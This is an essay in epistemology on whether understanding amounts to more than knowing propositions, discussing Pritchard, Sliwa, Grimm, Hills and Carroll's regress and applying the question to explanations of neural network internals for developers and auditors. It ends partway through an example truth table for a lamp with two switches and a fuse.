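# Whether explanations give understanding beyond the facts they state, and how this depends on the reader

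## The question and its terms

A student can memorize a textbook chapter on the tides and still be unable to say what would happen to the tides if the moon were twice as far away, a question the chapter doesn't answer. A classmate who remembers less of the wording works out that the tides would be much weaker. Most people would say that only the classmate understands the tides, even though both students accept everything in the chapter.

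Philosophers of science and epistemologists, who study knowledge, disagree about what the classmate has and the reciter lacks. Some think it is only more knowledge, or the same knowledge in better order. Others think that understanding is more than knowing any fixed set of statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a similar student, who memorizes facts, and adds that the opposite case is much harder to imagine, a person who understands a great deal but knows hardly anything. So knowledge clearly matters to understanding, and the dispute is over whether understanding involves anything more. The answer matters to anyone who writes explanations, which lately includes researchers who try to explain to developers and auditors what goes on inside AI models.

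For most of the modern period, epistemologists concentrated on knowledge of single facts, such as that it is raining. Grimm (2011) points out in *The Value of Understanding* that this was a narrowing, since several scholars think the Greek *episteme*, from which the field takes its name, is closer in meaning to "understanding" than to "knowledge". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), three philosophers did most to revive the topic around the end of the twentieth century. Catherine Elgin argued that the great achievements of science and art often aim at understanding, so a theory of knowledge alone cannot make sense of them. Linda Zagzebski thought it one-sided to study intellectual virtues while considering only one intellectual good. Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding, unlike knowledge, is worth more than its parts, such as truth and justification.

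### Propositions, explanations and kinds of understanding

A proposition is what a person asserts with a declarative sentence. "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) describes a proposition as something that a person can believe or assert and that is characteristically true or false, and he uses "fact" to mean a true proposition. Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is so.

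"Explanation" has a strict use and a loose one. In the strict use, which goes back to Carl Hempel, a good scientific explanation is a valid argument that deduces a description of the event from at least one general law and a statement of the conditions. To explain why a metal bar rusted, one states what the bar is made of and how moist the air was, adds a law connecting these with rust, and deduces that the bar rusted. The argument is an explanation even if nobody reads it. In *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) describe explanation in this sense as a relation between two terms, the thing that explains and the thing explained. Understanding always has a third term, a person. In the loose use, which Peter Achinstein defended, explaining is an act by which someone tries to make something understandable, and how good the explanation is depends partly on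 its audience. This use covers diagrams and worked examples as well as arguments, and it is more useful for examining what a reader gets from an explanation.

People also use "understand" for very different things. Gordon (2012), in *Is There Propositional Understanding?*, lists three forms: understanding *that* the meeting is at three, understanding *why* a building is closing down, and understanding human biology. She argues that understanding *that* something is so is not a separate kind of understanding. A traveller who says "I understand that my flight was cancelled" normally means only that she knows it, and would probably correct herself if another passenger asked whether she had further information.

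That leaves two kinds of understanding. Understanding-why concerns why a particular thing is so. Objectual understanding concerns a whole subject matter or system, such as biology, a machine or global warming. Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, gives two reasons for thinking that objectual understanding is not just a collection of cases of understanding-why. A person might be able to explain many separate facts about global warming without knowing how the explanations fit together. And eighteenth-century biologists, who classified animals without explaining them, could still predict whether a newly found species would be warm-blooded, which looks like some understanding of the animal kingdom. The biology case is weaker, since one could equally call what they had well-ordered knowledge about animals.

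Philosophers usually use the word "grasping" for whatever separates understanding something from merely accepting a statement about it. Grasping how things are connected is supposed to take more than assenting to a proposition, which is all that belief requires. The word is close to a metaphor, and philosophers often don't explain it in literal terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits the problem into two questions: what sort of mental relation grasping is (a kind of knowledge, an ability, or something else), and what sort of thing a person grasps (propositions, systems, or relationships).

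### The thing understood and its representation

John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding, which is the thing understood, from its vehicle, which is the representation through which someone understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his distinction with a map of Midtown Manhattan. When a visitor studies the map and comes to understand how the streets and landmarks are laid out, the streets and landmarks are the object and the map is the vehicle. The map would be the object if someone studied its colours and lettering, but people don't ordinarily use maps this way.

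Baumberger applies the same distinction to each kind of understanding. When someone understands why an event occurred, the vehicle is an explanation and the object is the event. When someone understands a subject matter, the vehicle is larger, such as a whole theory. He also shows why it is a mistake to confuse the vehicle with the object. Chemists once held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. A historian today can understand that theory, but nobody can understand combustion through it, because it is false. Similarly, the student who recites the chapter may understand the sentences fairly well but understand very little about the tides. "Understanding the sentences" can also mean more than one thing. Carter, Gordon and Grodniewicz argue in *Understanding a Communicated Thought* that understanding a proposition differs from understanding the words that express it, and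 is a form of objectual understanding.

Writers do not always keep the objects of understanding distinct from its vehicles. Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, lists maps, graphs, pictures and models among the "non-propositional" *objects* of understanding, although by his own earlier distinction a map is normally a vehicle. This may be a slip, and it invites the mistaken inference that sentences cannot state what a map conveys because a map is not a sentence. Someone could write out everything on a street map, junction by junction.

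### Three claims under one word

Philosophers who call understanding non-propositional may be making any of three claims, and it helps to give them names.

According to the *structure claim*, what a person understands is a structure in the world, not a proposition. Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, takes understanding to be the comprehension of non-propositional structures of reality, such as automobiles, pieces of music, a person's character and networks of causes. One can accept this and still hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Greco holds that understanding is systematic knowledge of dependence relations (how one thing depends on another, as an effect depends on its cause or a whole on its parts) and that a series of lectures can pass it on. Stephen Grimm likewise reduces understanding-why to knowledge of causes, though, as Morita (2024) notes, he holds that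 this knowledge is not propositional. On its own, the structure claim may not distinguish understanding from ordinary belief, since ordinary beliefs also seem to be about things in the world. For example, a driver who reads the fuel gauge and believes that the tank is half empty has a belief about the fuel, which is not a proposition either.

According to the *ability claim*, the state of a person who understands is an ability, not a belief. Alison Hills describes it as "cognitive control". Suppose someone accepts on a friend's word that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. On Hills's account, this person does not yet understand why giving is right. She would also have to be able to work with the connection between the two statements, for instance by drawing further conclusions from it. She would be working with a pair of propositions, so a philosopher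 can accept the ability claim and reject the structure claim. The main threat to the ability claim is Stanley's argument that knowing how to do something is the same as knowing a fact. If he is right, and if the abilities in question are cases of knowing how, then a person who has them has propositional knowledge.

The *insufficiency claim* is that someone could know every proposition on any fixed, finite list and still fail to understand. The claim requires no special objects and no special mental state. Everything the classmate knows about the tides may be an ordinary proposition, but she can produce a new one for each new question, and there is no limit to the questions. A sceptic will answer that the chapter only lacked the right sentence. If it had included the rule that the moon's tidal effect falls with the cube of its distance, the reciter could have said that doubling the distance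 cuts the effect to an eighth. Baumberger replies to arguments of this type that a person might have the further knowledge too and still be unable to apply it to a new situation. Much of the argument over reducing understanding to knowledge depends on whether that reply works.

The structure claim and the insufficiency claim can each be true without the other. A street grid is a structure, but a finite list of sentences might describe it completely, in which case the structure claim would hold for it without the insufficiency claim. The insufficiency claim could also be true just because the list is endless, even if each item on it is something a person simply believes. The ability claim does imply the insufficiency claim, unless knowing some list of propositions guarantees having the ability. An argument for one of the three claims is therefore not automatically an argument for the others,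 and it is not always clear in the literature which one is at stake.

The opposing view is reductionism, which in the narrow sense used here holds that understanding is nothing more than propositional knowledge. In *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Hannon applies the label more widely, to any view on which understanding is a kind of knowledge. He therefore counts Grimm and Greco as reductionists, though Grimm is not one in the narrow sense.

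### Understanding, the feeling of it, and truth

Hempel distrusted the notion of understanding, and with good reason. A poor explanation can remove a person's puzzlement and leave a strong sense of having understood, as conspiracy theories do for some people. He therefore thought that explanations should be judged by objective tests, not by psychological satisfaction. Trout (2002) went further in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, arguing that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, yet drives people's judgments of which explanations to accept.

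De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, answered Trout's challenge by distinguishing understanding from the feeling of understanding. He agrees that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. It does not follow that understanding is a mere feeling, any more than knowledge is one because people sometimes feel sure and are wrong. Michael Scriven had made a similar point against Hempel in 1962, when he observed that understanding, like knowing, is objectively testable and that examiners test it all the time. De Regt and colleagues report that Peter Lipton and Grimm both see some epistemic value in the "aha" experience. But the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are quite wrong, so a reader's own report of having understood is weak evidence.

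Better evidence of understanding comes from what the reader can do. Petri Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, proposes that the range and precision of a person's predictions about "what if" cases roughly measure how much they understand. He does not equate the two, since someone may predict how a thing will behave without being able to explain why, and science requires the explanation too.

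Understanding seems to require getting the facts mostly right. A central belief in Copernicus's theory, that the earth travels round the sun in a circle, was false. Elgin argues that he nevertheless understood the motion of the planets to some degree, and better than Ptolemy's followers did. Kvanvig allows false beliefs only about peripheral matters, and thinks we credit Copernicus with "understanding" as a courtesy. Elgin's view fits ordinary usage better, but it leaves open how far from the truth a central belief can be before no understanding remains.

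### Neural networks and the people who need to understand them

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a very long series of simple calculations. The program converts the input into numbers and passes them through many layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple rule. Suppose a unit receives 4 and 1, its stored numbers are 0.5 and −1, and its rule is to replace any negative total with zero. The total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the unit passes on 1. If it receives 2 and 3 instead, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so it passes on 0.

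The stored numbers are the network's weights. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The numbers that the units pass on are the activations, and they change with every input. The weights and activations together are the model's internals.

Anyone who has the model's files can read all the weights and record all the activations. In a large model these are billions of numbers, but they still form a finite list of true propositions. The weights and the network's layout together determine what the network will compute from any input. Yet a person who had the whole list would understand the model no better than the student understands the memorized chapter, and probably worse. A reductionist can accept this and reply that the list contains the wrong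 propositions, because it gives individual numbers and the person needs to know how large groups of them work together.

An explanation of a model's internals is an attempt to convey something at that larger scale, using words, diagrams or examples. A researcher might notice that a certain pattern of activations is strong whenever the text mentions a deadline, and label the pattern "deadlines". Researchers call such a pattern a feature when they treat it as standing for one thing. The label is meant to help the reader understand the network, but a neat label can give the feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate.

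Developers and auditors have the most use for such explanations. Developers build and train a model, and they can change its data, training or weights when they find a fault. Auditors examine a model to judge whether it is safe, lawful or as good as its makers claim. They may work in a separate team at the same company, at an outside firm or for a government, and they often see less of the model than its developers do. An auditor investigating why a model turned down one loan application needs understanding-why, while one deciding whether a hospital may rely on a model needs something closer to objectual understanding, because the hospital's patients will include cases on which nobody has tested the model.

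## Why knowing the facts may not amount to understanding

### The child and the faulty wiring

A house burns down because of faulty wiring. The owner's young son asks why, and his father tells him it was the wiring. The father is reliable about such things and the boy believes him, so the boy seems to know that faulty wiring caused the fire, and therefore to know why the house burned down. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard (2009), in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why.

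Paulina Sliwa defends reductionism in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), where she also sets out this argument against it. The father and son both know that faulty wiring caused the fire. They therefore have the same propositional knowledge about why the house burned down, so they both know why it did. But only the father understands why. The difference between them can't lie in what they know, so knowing why something happened isn't enough for understanding why.

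Sliwa denies that the father and the boy have the same propositional knowledge. Before he heard about the wiring, the father knew that frayed cables can throw sparks, that heaters can set curtains alight and that people sometimes burn their houses for the insurance money. Learning that faulty wiring caused the fire therefore let him rule out many other causes. The boy had few possibilities in mind, perhaps only "somebody lit it" and "it just happened", so he learned much less from the same sentence. For all he knows, "faulty wiring" could mean that the television exploded. In Sliwa's view, the father's better understanding of the fire is just his greater knowledge about it. Kareem Khalifa, another reductionist, also attributes the boy's lack of understanding to not knowing how bad wiring causes fires.

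If knowing why is enough for understanding why, then the boy understands why his house burned down, which sounds wrong. Sliwa accepts that he understands it a little. She adds that if he has no idea what faulty wiring is, he doesn't know that it caused the fire either, only that something the grown-ups call "faulty wiring" did. That is persuasive about such a boy, but less so about one who knows that wiring means the cables in the wall and faulty means broken, and who thinks that broken things just stop working. He surely knows what his father told him, yet many people would hesitate to say that he understands why the house burned down. Sliwa attributes this hesitation to speakers raising the standard for "understand" when they contrast it with "know".

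She has more trouble explaining why "He knows why it burned down, but he doesn't understand why" sounds natural. She answers that "knows why" sometimes means only that a person knows a certain sentence to be true. In support, she points out that we would infer from the remark that there is something about the fire he doesn't know. That inference is sound, but it gives her little support, because nearly everyone is ignorant of something about nearly every fire.

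Still, her reply blocks Pritchard's argument. The father and son differ in dozens of facts, so the case can't separate understanding from knowledge. But it doesn't follow that the missing facts would be enough for understanding. Testing that requires a case in which somebody supplies them. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, comes closer to such a case. He imagines that his car's gauges stop working and a mechanic blames the ignition switch. Grimm has excellent reason to believe the mechanic, but he can't see how a bad switch would have this effect. He also imagines a teacher telling him that a certain proof explains a theorem. The key, the teacher says, is that one element is divisible by another. Grimm accepts this but still doesn't see why the theorem holds. The teacher can go on to describe how each part of the proof depends on the others, and the pupil can accept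 every remark on trust. Grimm thinks that accepting such remarks, however many, doesn't amount to grasping the proof.

Real pupils usually see the point after enough remarks, so the claim that no number of remarks is enough needs an argument. The best-known argument is more than a century old.

### Carroll's regress

In 1895 the journal *Mind* printed a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The two of them discuss a small piece of geometry:

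- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles says that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise points out that this is a further claim, and asks Achilles to write it down as C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. He accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise has him write that down as D, and accepts it too. Achilles then adds E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. He has recorded a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

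Achilles wants the Tortoise to conclude Z from statements the Tortoise already accepts, but each time he only gives the Tortoise another statement to accept. A rule of inference added as a premise is one more statement to draw conclusions from, so adding it won't help a reasoner who never draws any. Gilbert Ryle later applied this to teaching. A student can memorize the rule that from "p" and "if p then q" one may infer "q", but may still be unable to make such an inference when he needs to.

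Carter and colleagues turn the regress into an argument about objectual understanding. They argue that knowing propositions about geometry, however many, isn't enough to understand it, because a pupil could learn each one separately from a trusted teacher and put none of them together. A reductionist will say that this pupil lacks facts about which propositions support or explain which. Following Carroll, one can answer that the pupil could take those facts on trust too, and make as little use of them as of the rest. Carter and colleagues report that philosophers widely reject reducing objectual understanding to knowledge, while reducing understanding-why to knowledge has more defenders. Khalifa's work suggests that reductionists could respond by first reducing objectual understanding to understanding-why.

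The regress shows that inferring is different from accepting one more premise. Anyone who infers must therefore have some disposition to move from premises to conclusions, and this disposition can't itself be a premise. If knowing a proposition only requires accepting it on good grounds, then the insufficiency claim is true, because a person could know everything on a list of any length and understand nothing.

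But ordinary belief needs such a disposition too. Suppose a woman says that the shop closes at five, that it is now six, and that if both of these are true the shop is shut. She then walks there to buy milk and is astonished to find the door locked. Most people would doubt that she had really believed all three things. Similarly, the Tortoise may not believe C, even though he says he does, because his refusal to conclude Z is evidence that he doesn't. In a footnote, Grimm makes the related suggestion that accepting "A because of B", rather than just saying the words, may already require some ability to tell how a change in B would affect A. He thinks that belief can be thin or thick, and he models the thick kind on knowledge of arithmetic. One person can accept that 2 + 2 = 4 because a reliable person said so, while another can see that it couldn't be otherwise. Both know it, but only the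 second does more than assent. So Grimm concludes, in this early paper, that understanding is a kind of knowledge after all.

If belief is thick in this way, then knowing the propositions on a list involves drawing some inferences from them, and the regress can't start. These inferences are probably only short steps, since a student can believe the axioms behind a hard theorem without being able to prove it. So for any finite list about a rich enough subject, a person could fully believe all of it, draw the obvious conclusions, and still be unable to answer an examiner's questions. In that form, the insufficiency claim survives the reply. Carroll gives little support to the ability claim, because every believer has the disposition he shows to be necessary. The regress has no bearing on the structure claim.

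### Luck

Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, most epistemologists have held that a true belief isn't knowledge if it is true only by luck, even when the believer has good grounds for it. For example, someone who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time. If this kind of luck can rule out knowledge without ruling out understanding, the two are different states.

Kvanvig thinks a person can understand why something happened without knowing the facts that explain it. His example is a student who reads a library book about why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth century to the late nineteenth. Everything in the book is true, she remembers it, and she can answer questions about it. In Carter and colleagues' version, the book is accurate by accident, because a printing error happened to correct all of the author's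 mistakes. In Grimm's version, the book is sound, but most others on the subject are full of errors and she could easily have picked one of those. In both cases, Kvanvig concludes that she understands why the Comanches dominated the plains, although she doesn't know the things she has read.

In the printing story, her beliefs match the facts only by luck, whereas in the library story they come from a sound source and the luck lies in her surroundings. Philosophers call this second kind of luck environmental luck, and Pritchard holds that it is the only kind that destroys knowledge while leaving understanding intact. He describes someone who learns why his house burned down by asking the fire officer, when he could just as easily have asked an impostor. In a similar case from Alison Hills, which Sliwa discusses at length, a school receives wildly inaccurate history textbooks, and one pupil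 happens to get the only good copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. On Hills's view, she doesn't know why he was evil, but she does understand why, because she has the right reason and could reason in the same way about similar people.

Grimm answers with cases in which luck seems to destroy understanding too. Someone slips a hallucinogen into Albert's coffee, and he hallucinates his dog bumping the table and a vase crashing to the floor. By coincidence, this is really happening in front of him. All his beliefs are true, and he has connected them correctly, but it would be odd to say that he understands why the vase fell when he could just as easily have hallucinated a cat. Grimm seems right about this, and the case counts against the printing version of Kvanvig's story.

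Grimm's example of environmental luck is a blacksmith who plays a trick. He puts chestnuts on a red-hot anvil and times his hammer to graze each one just as the heat bursts it. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer actually smashes the chestnut. Becky, a passerby, thinks that the blow shattered it. She is right, though on any other day she would have been wrong. Grimm says that she doesn't understand why it shattered. This is less clear than in Albert's case, since Becky saw a hammer hit a chestnut and drew the correct conclusion, and some readers will think that she did understand it on that occasion.

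Grimm's better argument appeals to what people say about an example from John Hawthorne. Six children look up the capital of Austria in six different books, only one of which gives Vienna. Hawthorne reports that when people have to say which child knows the capital, they pick the one with the right book rather than saying that none of them knows. This is one philosopher's report and not a survey, but it suggests that people often grant knowledge despite environmental luck. They stop granting it if they are told that the author of the right book got his answer from a Ouija board. Grimm thinks judgments about understanding follow the same pattern. On his view, a reader whose one reliable book on the Comanches came from a reliable historian both knows and understands, while a reader whose book came from a Ouija board does neither.

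Sliwa reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Luck of this sort is common. Suppose a detective is about to charge a jilted lover with murder when a spider running across the floor draws her eye to a clue that points to somebody else. She was very lucky, but she still knows who did it. Sliwa also notes that it sounds contradictory to say "He understands why the bridge collapsed, but he doesn't know why it collapsed". If the lucky reader clearly understood without knowing, it should sound fine to say the same kind of thing about her.

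The reductionists, then, seem to have the stronger case on environmental luck, although judgments about such cases are not very firm. But even if Kvanvig is right and the student understands without knowing, she still *believes* a set of true propositions about the Comanches, and nothing in the example rules out that her understanding consists in believing them. If the luck argument works, it refutes reductionism by showing that understanding isn't knowledge, but it doesn't support the structure claim, the ability claim or the insufficiency claim.

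### Degrees

Carter and colleagues set out an argument that understanding a subject can't be the same as knowing a conjunction of propositions about it. People understand a subject more or less well, but on the usual view they either know a proposition, such as that Vienna is the capital of Austria, or they don't. The same goes for a long conjunction of propositions.

The reductionist can easily reply that a person can know more or fewer propositions. For Sliwa, the father understands the fire better than his son does because he knows more about it. She doesn't try to say how to measure amounts of knowledge, which is hard to do. An insurance clerk who has memorized the serial number of every appliance in the house knows many facts about the fire, but may understand it less well than an electrician who has only seen the fuse box. Presumably only the facts that bear on why the fire started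 should count. Even then, the two students of the tides pose a problem, because the one who understands more remembers less of the chapter. To get the right result, the reductionist has to credit her with answers she hasn't worked out yet. She may already know those answers implicitly, or she may only be able to find them, and the argument from degrees can't show which.

### Structures

Linda Zagzebski thinks understanding is not propositional because what people try to understand is usually connected, whereas knowledge can be of isolated things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, I can know that it is raining and know very little about what rain is, why it is falling or when it will stop. Understanding even something as small as why the coffee spilled involves linking the cup to the table and the table to the knee that jogged it.

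But the fact that what we understand is connected does not show that it is not propositional. Propositions can state connections, as "the coffee spilled because a knee jogged the table" does. They also have parts that fit together in a certain order. As a sign of this, Carter and colleagues note that anyone who can think that a chair is next to a table can also think that the table is next to the chair. They also treat a proposition as something that a person can understand well or badly. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, and a bored fourteen-year-old can both read that Grigory Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture. They take in the same proposition, but Tao understands it far better. So even when the object of understanding is a proposition, there is a gap between taking it in and understanding it. A reductionist will explain this gap as Sliwa explained the one between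 father and son, by saying that Tao knows more topology.

A better argument for the structure claim starts from Jaegwon Kim's question about where the connections are that a person sees when she understands something. If Hempel was right about the rusty bar, she sees that one sentence follows from others she accepts, so the connections hold among the contents of her beliefs. Alternatively, she sees how moisture made the metal rust, which is a connection in the world. This second answer is more plausible, since a chemist who studies rust wants to understand rust. However, Michael Strevens has shown how to combine the two. On his account, the right kind of deductive argument represents a causal process, and a person grasps the process by following the argument. She then understands a structure in the world by means of a set of propositions. The structure claim survives, but a reductionist can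 accept it in this form, because he can say that the person knows propositions *about* the structure. An objection to his view would need a structure with something in it that no proposition states. Among Zagzebski's examples, a piece of music looks more promising than an automobile.

She also holds that understanding is transparent, meaning that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. This is hard to reconcile with the structure claim. In Grimm's counterexample, you find your refrigerator dark and warm inside, notice that it is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped working. In fact, a short circuit stopped it, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. You have misunderstood, and you couldn't have discovered this by introspection. If the things we understand are structures of reality, we can be wrong about them in this way, so it is better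 to hold the structure claim without transparency.

### Whether the abilities are anything more than knowledge

Up to this point the reductionists have mostly been defending themselves. Their positive case is aimed at the ability claim.

Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding: not know-how*, grants that understanding why something happened takes abilities, including those on Hills's demanding list, such as giving the explanation in one's own words and drawing conclusions about similar cases. But she argues that plain knowledge takes abilities as well. A driver needs eyesight to know that a traffic light is red, and a good detective relies on a trained sense of which witnesses to trust, but what each comes to know is still a proposition. Sullivan contrasts these abilities with bodily skills like centring clay on a potter's wheel, which nobody can count on learning from instructional videos. Explaining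 and drawing conclusions seem to her much more like the detective's ability than the potter's. The fact that understanding involves abilities therefore doesn't show that it isn't propositional, since by the same reasoning no knowledge would be propositional. Khalifa agrees that the abilities are ordinary ones.

This is a strong objection to a quick argument for the ability claim. Sullivan is less convincing when she tries to derive all of the abilities on Hills's list from ordinary knowledge. She argues roughly that anyone who knows the cause of a fire would also have been right about it if things had been slightly different, and so can already draw the right conclusion about the slightly different case. In her version of the house fire, a box of old nine-volt batteries threw sparks, and the owner tells his daughter that batteries caused the fire. If a candle had caused it, he would have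 told her so and she would have believed him, so her belief tracks the facts, as knowledge should. Yet she has no idea whether AA batteries in the same box would have started a fire. Her belief would have been right in other circumstances, but that doesn't enable her to say what would happen in them. Her father can say because he knows more about batteries, not just because he knows the cause, which brings us back to Sliwa's reply.

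Sullivan acknowledges that non-reductionists have other options. They can argue that what a person grasps is not a proposition, in which case her argument does not affect the structure claim. Or they can hold that grasping is an attitude to propositions, but a different one from knowing. In *Expert Knowing*, Mumm (2016) takes a position of this second kind, treating understanding as a propositional attitude of its own, although how much a person understands still depends on how much she knows.

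Christoph Kelp objects to the view that understanding is an ability to draw inferences. He imagines an agent that knows everything about some subject, including how every fact in it depends on the others, but is wholly passive and never works anything out. On this view, the agent would not understand the subject. That is hard to believe, because it is hard to say what the agent is missing. It doesn't need to infer what would happen if things were different, since it already knows. Perhaps humans need the ability to draw inferences only to make up for knowledge they lack.

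This is not an objection to the insufficiency claim, which concerns only finite lists. It is also unclear whether an agent would know anything if it did nothing with its knowledge, not even answer a question with the right item. An agent that can answer questions this way has an ability, though a basic one.

Kelp's own account is that understanding is well-connected knowledge. As Carter and colleagues describe his view, the connections that matter are basing relations, in which a person holds one belief on the basis of another. The two students of the tides fit this account. The reciter holds every belief on the authority of the textbook, while her classmate holds some of them on the basis of others. Two people could therefore know the same propositions and differ in understanding, because they base their beliefs differently. This is a concession for reductionism in the narrow sense, since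 understanding would still be a kind of knowledge but would depend on more than which propositions a person knows.

The most ambitious reductionist argument starts from intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, which Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended in 2001. On their account, knowing how to centre clay is knowing, about a particular way of moving your hands, that it is a way for you to centre clay. One objection is that a beginner can watch an expert, correctly think "that is a way for me to do it", and still ruin the pot. Stanley and Williamson answer that someone who knows how must think of the way under what they call a practical mode of presentation. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something, and the same thing can be thought about in different ways. For example, a man may see in a shop mirror that somebody has a stain on his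 shirt without realizing that he is looking at himself. He knows a fact about himself, but not in the way that would lead him to wipe off the stain.

A defender of the ability claim could accept all this and still say that the relevant abilities are not cases of knowing how, since knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it. A pianist with two broken wrists, for example, still knows how to play but can't. Sullivan thinks neither side needs to settle whether intellectualism is true, because in her view understanding why something happened is not practical know-how.

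Intellectualism does less damage to the insufficiency claim. Suppose the chapter on the tides had said that dividing by the cube of the distance is a way to work out the moon's effect. The reciter could learn this sentence along with the others, and know that it is true, without thinking of the method in the practical way that would let her use it. Stanley and Williamson can insist that her classmate's advantage consists entirely in propositional knowledge, but they can't guarantee that a reader who learns the proposition from a page will know it in the way the classmate does.

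## Understanding as the ability to work with a structure

One way to describe what the classmate has and the reciter lacks is to list what she can do. Alison Hills drew up such a list for understanding-why in her paper *Understanding Why*. Suppose, for the sake of one of her examples, that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. Someone who understands why it is wrong can normally do six things:

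- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain why it is wrong in her own words
- work out that eating meat is wrong from the information that the animals suffer
- reach the corresponding conclusion about a similar case from the corresponding information
- name the animals' suffering as the reason, given only that eating meat is wrong
- name the right reason in a similar case.

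A good memory gives a person some of the abilities on this list. If she has learned the sentence "eating meat is wrong because the animals suffer", she can supply either half when she hears the other. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, discusses Hills's case of someone who believes the sentence on the word of a reliable authority. When somebody asks her about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, she may have no answer. The abilities that concern similar cases therefore best distinguish her from a person who understands. They are also the hardest to test fairly. Whether fish suffer is a difficult question in biology, and someone who understands how suffering bears on what we may eat may still fail to answer it because she knows little about fish.

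Hills's list leaves open what a person must have in her head to do these things, and whether the abilities are anything special. Sullivan and Khalifa deny that they are.

### Seeing how one thing depends on another

Grimm thinks the abilities come from a particular way of knowing a cause. A father may know that his son has hives and can't breathe properly, and also know that the boy has just eaten peanuts, without connecting the two. He seems not to know that the boy is having the reaction *because* he ate the peanuts. Grimm looks for something more than knowledge of this proposition, since a person can accept a "because" sentence on good authority without thinking any further about it.

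As in his earlier paper, Grimm takes arithmetic as his model. Someone who trusts a calculator's answer that 207 + 86 = 293 doesn't see that the sum had to be 293, and a teacher who tells her so only gives her another statement to take on trust. Grimm thinks she lacks an insight into the numbers themselves, which no proposition about them can replace. He follows Laurence BonJour, who at first took propositions to be the objects of such insight but changed his mind after Paul Boghossian used Carroll's dialogue to argue against that view.

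A person can know a cause by grasping how a change in one thing would lead, or fail to lead, to a change in another. She grasps a relation between things in the world, which she may put into a sentence afterwards. In the house fire example, if the boy sees that the house would not have burned down with sound wiring, he understands a little of why it burned, though the fire chief understands more. Grimm compares a cook whose eyes water when he chops onions with a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible. The chemist can add that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect, and that an onion bred without them would not. Grimm says the cook understands less than the chemist but still understands. Otherwise nobody would understand anything until they had traced it down to basic physics.

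Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, calls the proposal ingenious but rejects it. He maintains that a person can have either understanding or knowledge of causes without the other, and he treats understanding as a kind of cognitive achievement instead. The analogy with arithmetic is open to attack. A person can see that 207 and 86 make 293 just by thinking about the numbers, but has to learn from experience, or from someone who has the experience, that bad wiring starts fires. So "seeing" probably means something different in the case of the fire than it does in arithmetic.

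Grimm says that his view does not depend on the analogy. Without it, he can still claim that a person who grasps a cause can answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "what if things had been different?" questions. This is a reasonable account of the ability, but it is weaker support for the claim that the thing grasped is not a proposition, because "if the wiring had been sound, the house would not have burned" is also a proposition.

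Grimm also concedes in a footnote that people sometimes seem to see connections that don't exist, and that it may be better to say they grasp a mental model of the connections. In the terms used here, the model is the vehicle of understanding and the connections are its object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his later picture of such models, which he compares to maps. Each point stands for a variable, and arrows run from causes to effects. In one example, a change in Z changes S, which then changes both X and R. Grimm calls these maps "mobile". A person who uses one properly works out what happens further along when a point changes, rather than only agreeing that the arrows are there.

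Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, proposes that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. He begins with the idea that understanding a thing has something to do with being able to manipulate it. The manipulation has to be mental, because an astronomer can understand a star without being able to move it. Whether a representation counts depends on its practical effects. Wilkenfeld applies the account to people and works of art as well as to events.

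Finnur Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* argues that a person can understand a phenomenon without having an explanation of it. She needs a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what the phenomenon depends on and what depends on it, and the more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better she understands. Dellsén also uses this kind of view to argue against reducing understanding to knowledge. In an example of his reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has a correct picture of how a car engine works and then gets misleading evidence that her informant was unreliable. Such evidence would normally destroy her knowledge, but Dellsén thinks she still understands the engine. This is plausible as long as she goes on using the picture. If the evidence makes her give it up, she will stop giving the right answers about engines, and it is less clear that she still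 understands them.

### The lamp with two switches

In a small invented example, we can count what a list leaves out. A lamp has two switches and a fuse. It is lit when exactly one switch is up and the fuse is intact, and otherwise dark. The switches and the fuse each have two possible states, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases.

| First switch | Second switch | Fuse | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | intact | dark |
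| up | down | intact | lit |
| down | up | intact | lit |
| down | down | intact | dark |
| up | up | blown | dark |
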